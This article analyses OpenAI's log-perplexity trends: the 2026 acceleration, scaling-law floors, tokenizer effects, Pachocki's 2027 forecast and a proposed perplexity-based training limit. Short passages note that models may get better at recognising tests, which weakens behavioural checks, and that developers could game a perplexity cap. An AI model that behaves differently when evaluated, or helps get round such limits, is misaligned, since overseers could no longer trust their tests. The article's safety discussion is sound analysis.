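The ratio depends heavily on which models mark the start and end of each period. GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. The next table assumes that GPT-4.5 scored 0.85, an illustrative value, and that GPT-5.2 scored the same as GPT-4. It dates GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

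| Models compared | Fall a year, first period | Fall a year, second period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-6.2 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-6.2 | About 0 | 0.16 | Not meaningful |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, then to GPT-6.2 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 1.7 |

Progress still speeds up in the last row, but by much less. By early 2025, OpenAI could train a base model with a considerably lower loss than GPT-4's. It then went back to smaller, cheaper models, so the loss of its newest model rose. Matching GPT-4's loss with a cheaper model is also progress, but a chart of losses against dates doesn't show it.

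Release dates add another distortion, because a base model's loss is fixed when pretraining ends, and a later pause in RL or safety testing delays the release without changing the score. OpenAI paused some training in August and September 2026 because of safety concerns, and it shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new Astra's gains relative to GPT-6 Astra. Shelving a model removes a point from a series of releases, so the next release shows two steps of improvement at once.

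If the pauses delayed GPT-6.2 by two months, then without them the loss would have fallen by about 0.20 a year since GPT-5.2 instead of 0.16. Removing delays that came after pretraining gives a better estimate of how fast OpenAI's methods are improving, but those delays should stay in an estimate of when more capable models reach the public.

The internal model has no release date. Using the day OpenAI published the series instead would increase the estimated rate of fall since GPT-5.2 to 0.19 a year, but partly because that date would leave out the months between training and release, which every other model's date includes. Dates for the end of each pretraining run would solve both problems.

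### Why equal steps are not equal achievements

Log-perplexity has no doubling time, because it is already a logarithm and falls towards a limit set by the unpredictable part of the text. For example, a programmer may choose either of two good names for a variable, and no amount of training will let a model predict which. OpenAI does not know how much of its test data is unpredictable in this way.

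This matters for how we read the slope. Researchers often describe the relation between loss and training compute with a scaling law of the form

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, E is the lower limit of the loss, and k and α are constants. OpenAI has not published E or α for its test data. The table assumes an α of 0.2 and shows the factor by which effective compute would have to grow for each of two 0.15 falls in loss.

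| Assumed floor (illustrative) | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5x | 3.0x |
| 0.4 | 5.7x | 15x |
| 0.6 | 27x | 1,000,000x |

If α were 0.1 instead, every factor in the table would be squared. The fall between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 could therefore represent anything from a 2.5-fold to a 750-fold gain in effective compute, even under these few assumptions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the gain was, so the sevenfold steeper slope does not mean that effective compute grew seven times as fast.

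The floor also makes it hard to interpret a future slowdown. With a floor of 0.6, a company whose methods improved at a constant rate would see its loss fall by less each year. Pachocki expects this, and also predicts that smaller reductions near the floor will bring larger gains in intelligence. The shrinking reductions follow from the formula, but past scores can't confirm the prediction about intelligence because nobody knows how close the models' losses were to the floor.

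### Why the losses fell

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration in October. Both could be right, because METR was judging a broad index of capabilities in one month, while OpenAI was explaining a year of pretraining.

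The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw thinks public information explains most of the jump (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 came five to six months after Spud. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had enough time for another, larger run.

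On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods that had accumulated, and used computing power it had previously been unable to put into a single large run. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

Earlier reporting supports the idea of a backlog. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. The next hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, to about 10^27 FLOP, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. That would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments. Researchers had also found ways to improve models with less compute, so OpenAI had good reason to wait.

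A rough calculation shows that such a backlog could be large enough. In the report's illustrative example, effective compute grows 15x a year, so two years of growth applied all at once would be a 225x increase. That is more than any of the factors for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 when α is 0.2, and more than two of the three when α is 0.1. OpenAI had used part of those gains to make models smaller, so the real backlog was probably below 225x. Even so, ordinary progress that arrived late could account for the whole fall without research speeding up.

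A catch-up of this kind happens only once, but on a chart of 2026 alone it looks like a steeper trend. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The internal model's loss is already about 0.03 below GPT-6.2's, which suggests that the fall had not slowed by November, but that model could be part of the same scale-up. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the training compute behind each model, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

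### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki thinks AI could bring about a sudden change by helping to find better pretraining algorithms. Discussions of automated AI research usually focus on how much of the work AI has taken over, which he thinks overlooks this possibility. In his view, new and surprising capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and later training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. A breakthrough in pretraining could therefore matter more than automating a much larger amount of other work.

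Pachocki concludes that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. His evidence that it could happen suddenly comes from mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to get answers, one after another, to questions that its staff had thought about for years. Pachocki argues that the same could happen in deep learning, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

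He partly concedes a weakness in the comparison when he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments. Researchers have to test a new pretraining method in training runs, whereas they can check a written proof without a large computer. His forecast therefore depends on whether small experiments are a good enough guide to large runs, an unsettled question on which the software intelligence explosion also depends.

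An avalanche could also end once AI had found the simple ideas that people had missed. Progress would then return to its old rate unless AI kept finding new ideas faster than people had.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. GPT-6.2 is at 0.76. At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, a model would reach that range in April or May 2027. At the rate before 2026, it would do so in 2029 or 2030. Pachocki extrapolated the range from a few past cases. He matched abilities to scores only after the abilities had appeared, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted them from the scores. OpenAI also changed its post-training over these years, so the abilities that appeared at 0.76 may not be due to pretraining alone.

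### Tokenizers, test data and other laboratories

The average loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the series corrects for this. If it doesn't, and the difference is 5%, the loss actually improved by about 0.05 during the apparently flat period. The fall in 2026 would then be less than four times as fast as before, instead of six times.

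The effect can be larger between companies. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on a set of Wikipedia articles and found that differences in tokenization changed measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Random error is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15, since every model predicts the same tokens and a few unusually hard ones would raise every model's loss. A greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code doesn't represent other code and text. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, so they may have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting text in general.

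A test on other models gives some reassurance that the results don't depend much on the kind of data used. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the base models behind 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. He used code, web text and miscellaneous data, all from after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three kinds of data were closely correlated, and his main results were the same with each. However, these were other companies' models and other code, so OpenAI's snapshot could still be unusual.

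Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between companies. Its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the data with OpenAI's permission, and both companies use the same tokenizer. At the 2026 rate of improvement, that puts MAI-2 Base about four and a half months behind GPT-6.2. The gap in general ability may be smaller, because OpenAI's training data could contain more code in the company's own style.

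Suleyman calls his company's access to the data a special case. Other laboratories would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on, and a way to keep it secret. Researchers at Google DeepMind also caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A model that has learned a common mistake will be very good at predicting text that contains it.

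### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would train a model beyond the first limit until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. He argues that the limits are necessary because he expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. He also doubts that AI will speed up safety research enough to keep pace with the fastest possible progress in pretraining.

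OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute. Better pretraining methods can make a model more capable without using more compute, but they still lower its loss. A perplexity limit would not cover improvements made after pretraining. To estimate roughly how large these are, Ivanov fitted a model that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokenizer. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores still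 rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) would remain if perplexity stopped falling.

If the same share applied to the public frontier, progress would slow from 14 points a year to about 7. At the old rate of five index points per doubling, the time horizon would then double about every eight months instead of every four. Ivanov considers this the largest slowdown a cap could cause, and warns that the result may not apply to closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and chips into RL and longer reasoning, which could then improve faster than they did in his data.

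Developers might also raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice something so crude, but smaller changes to a model's predictions could keep its perplexity above a required minimum. Companies have had no reason to try this so far, because lower perplexity has only benefited them.
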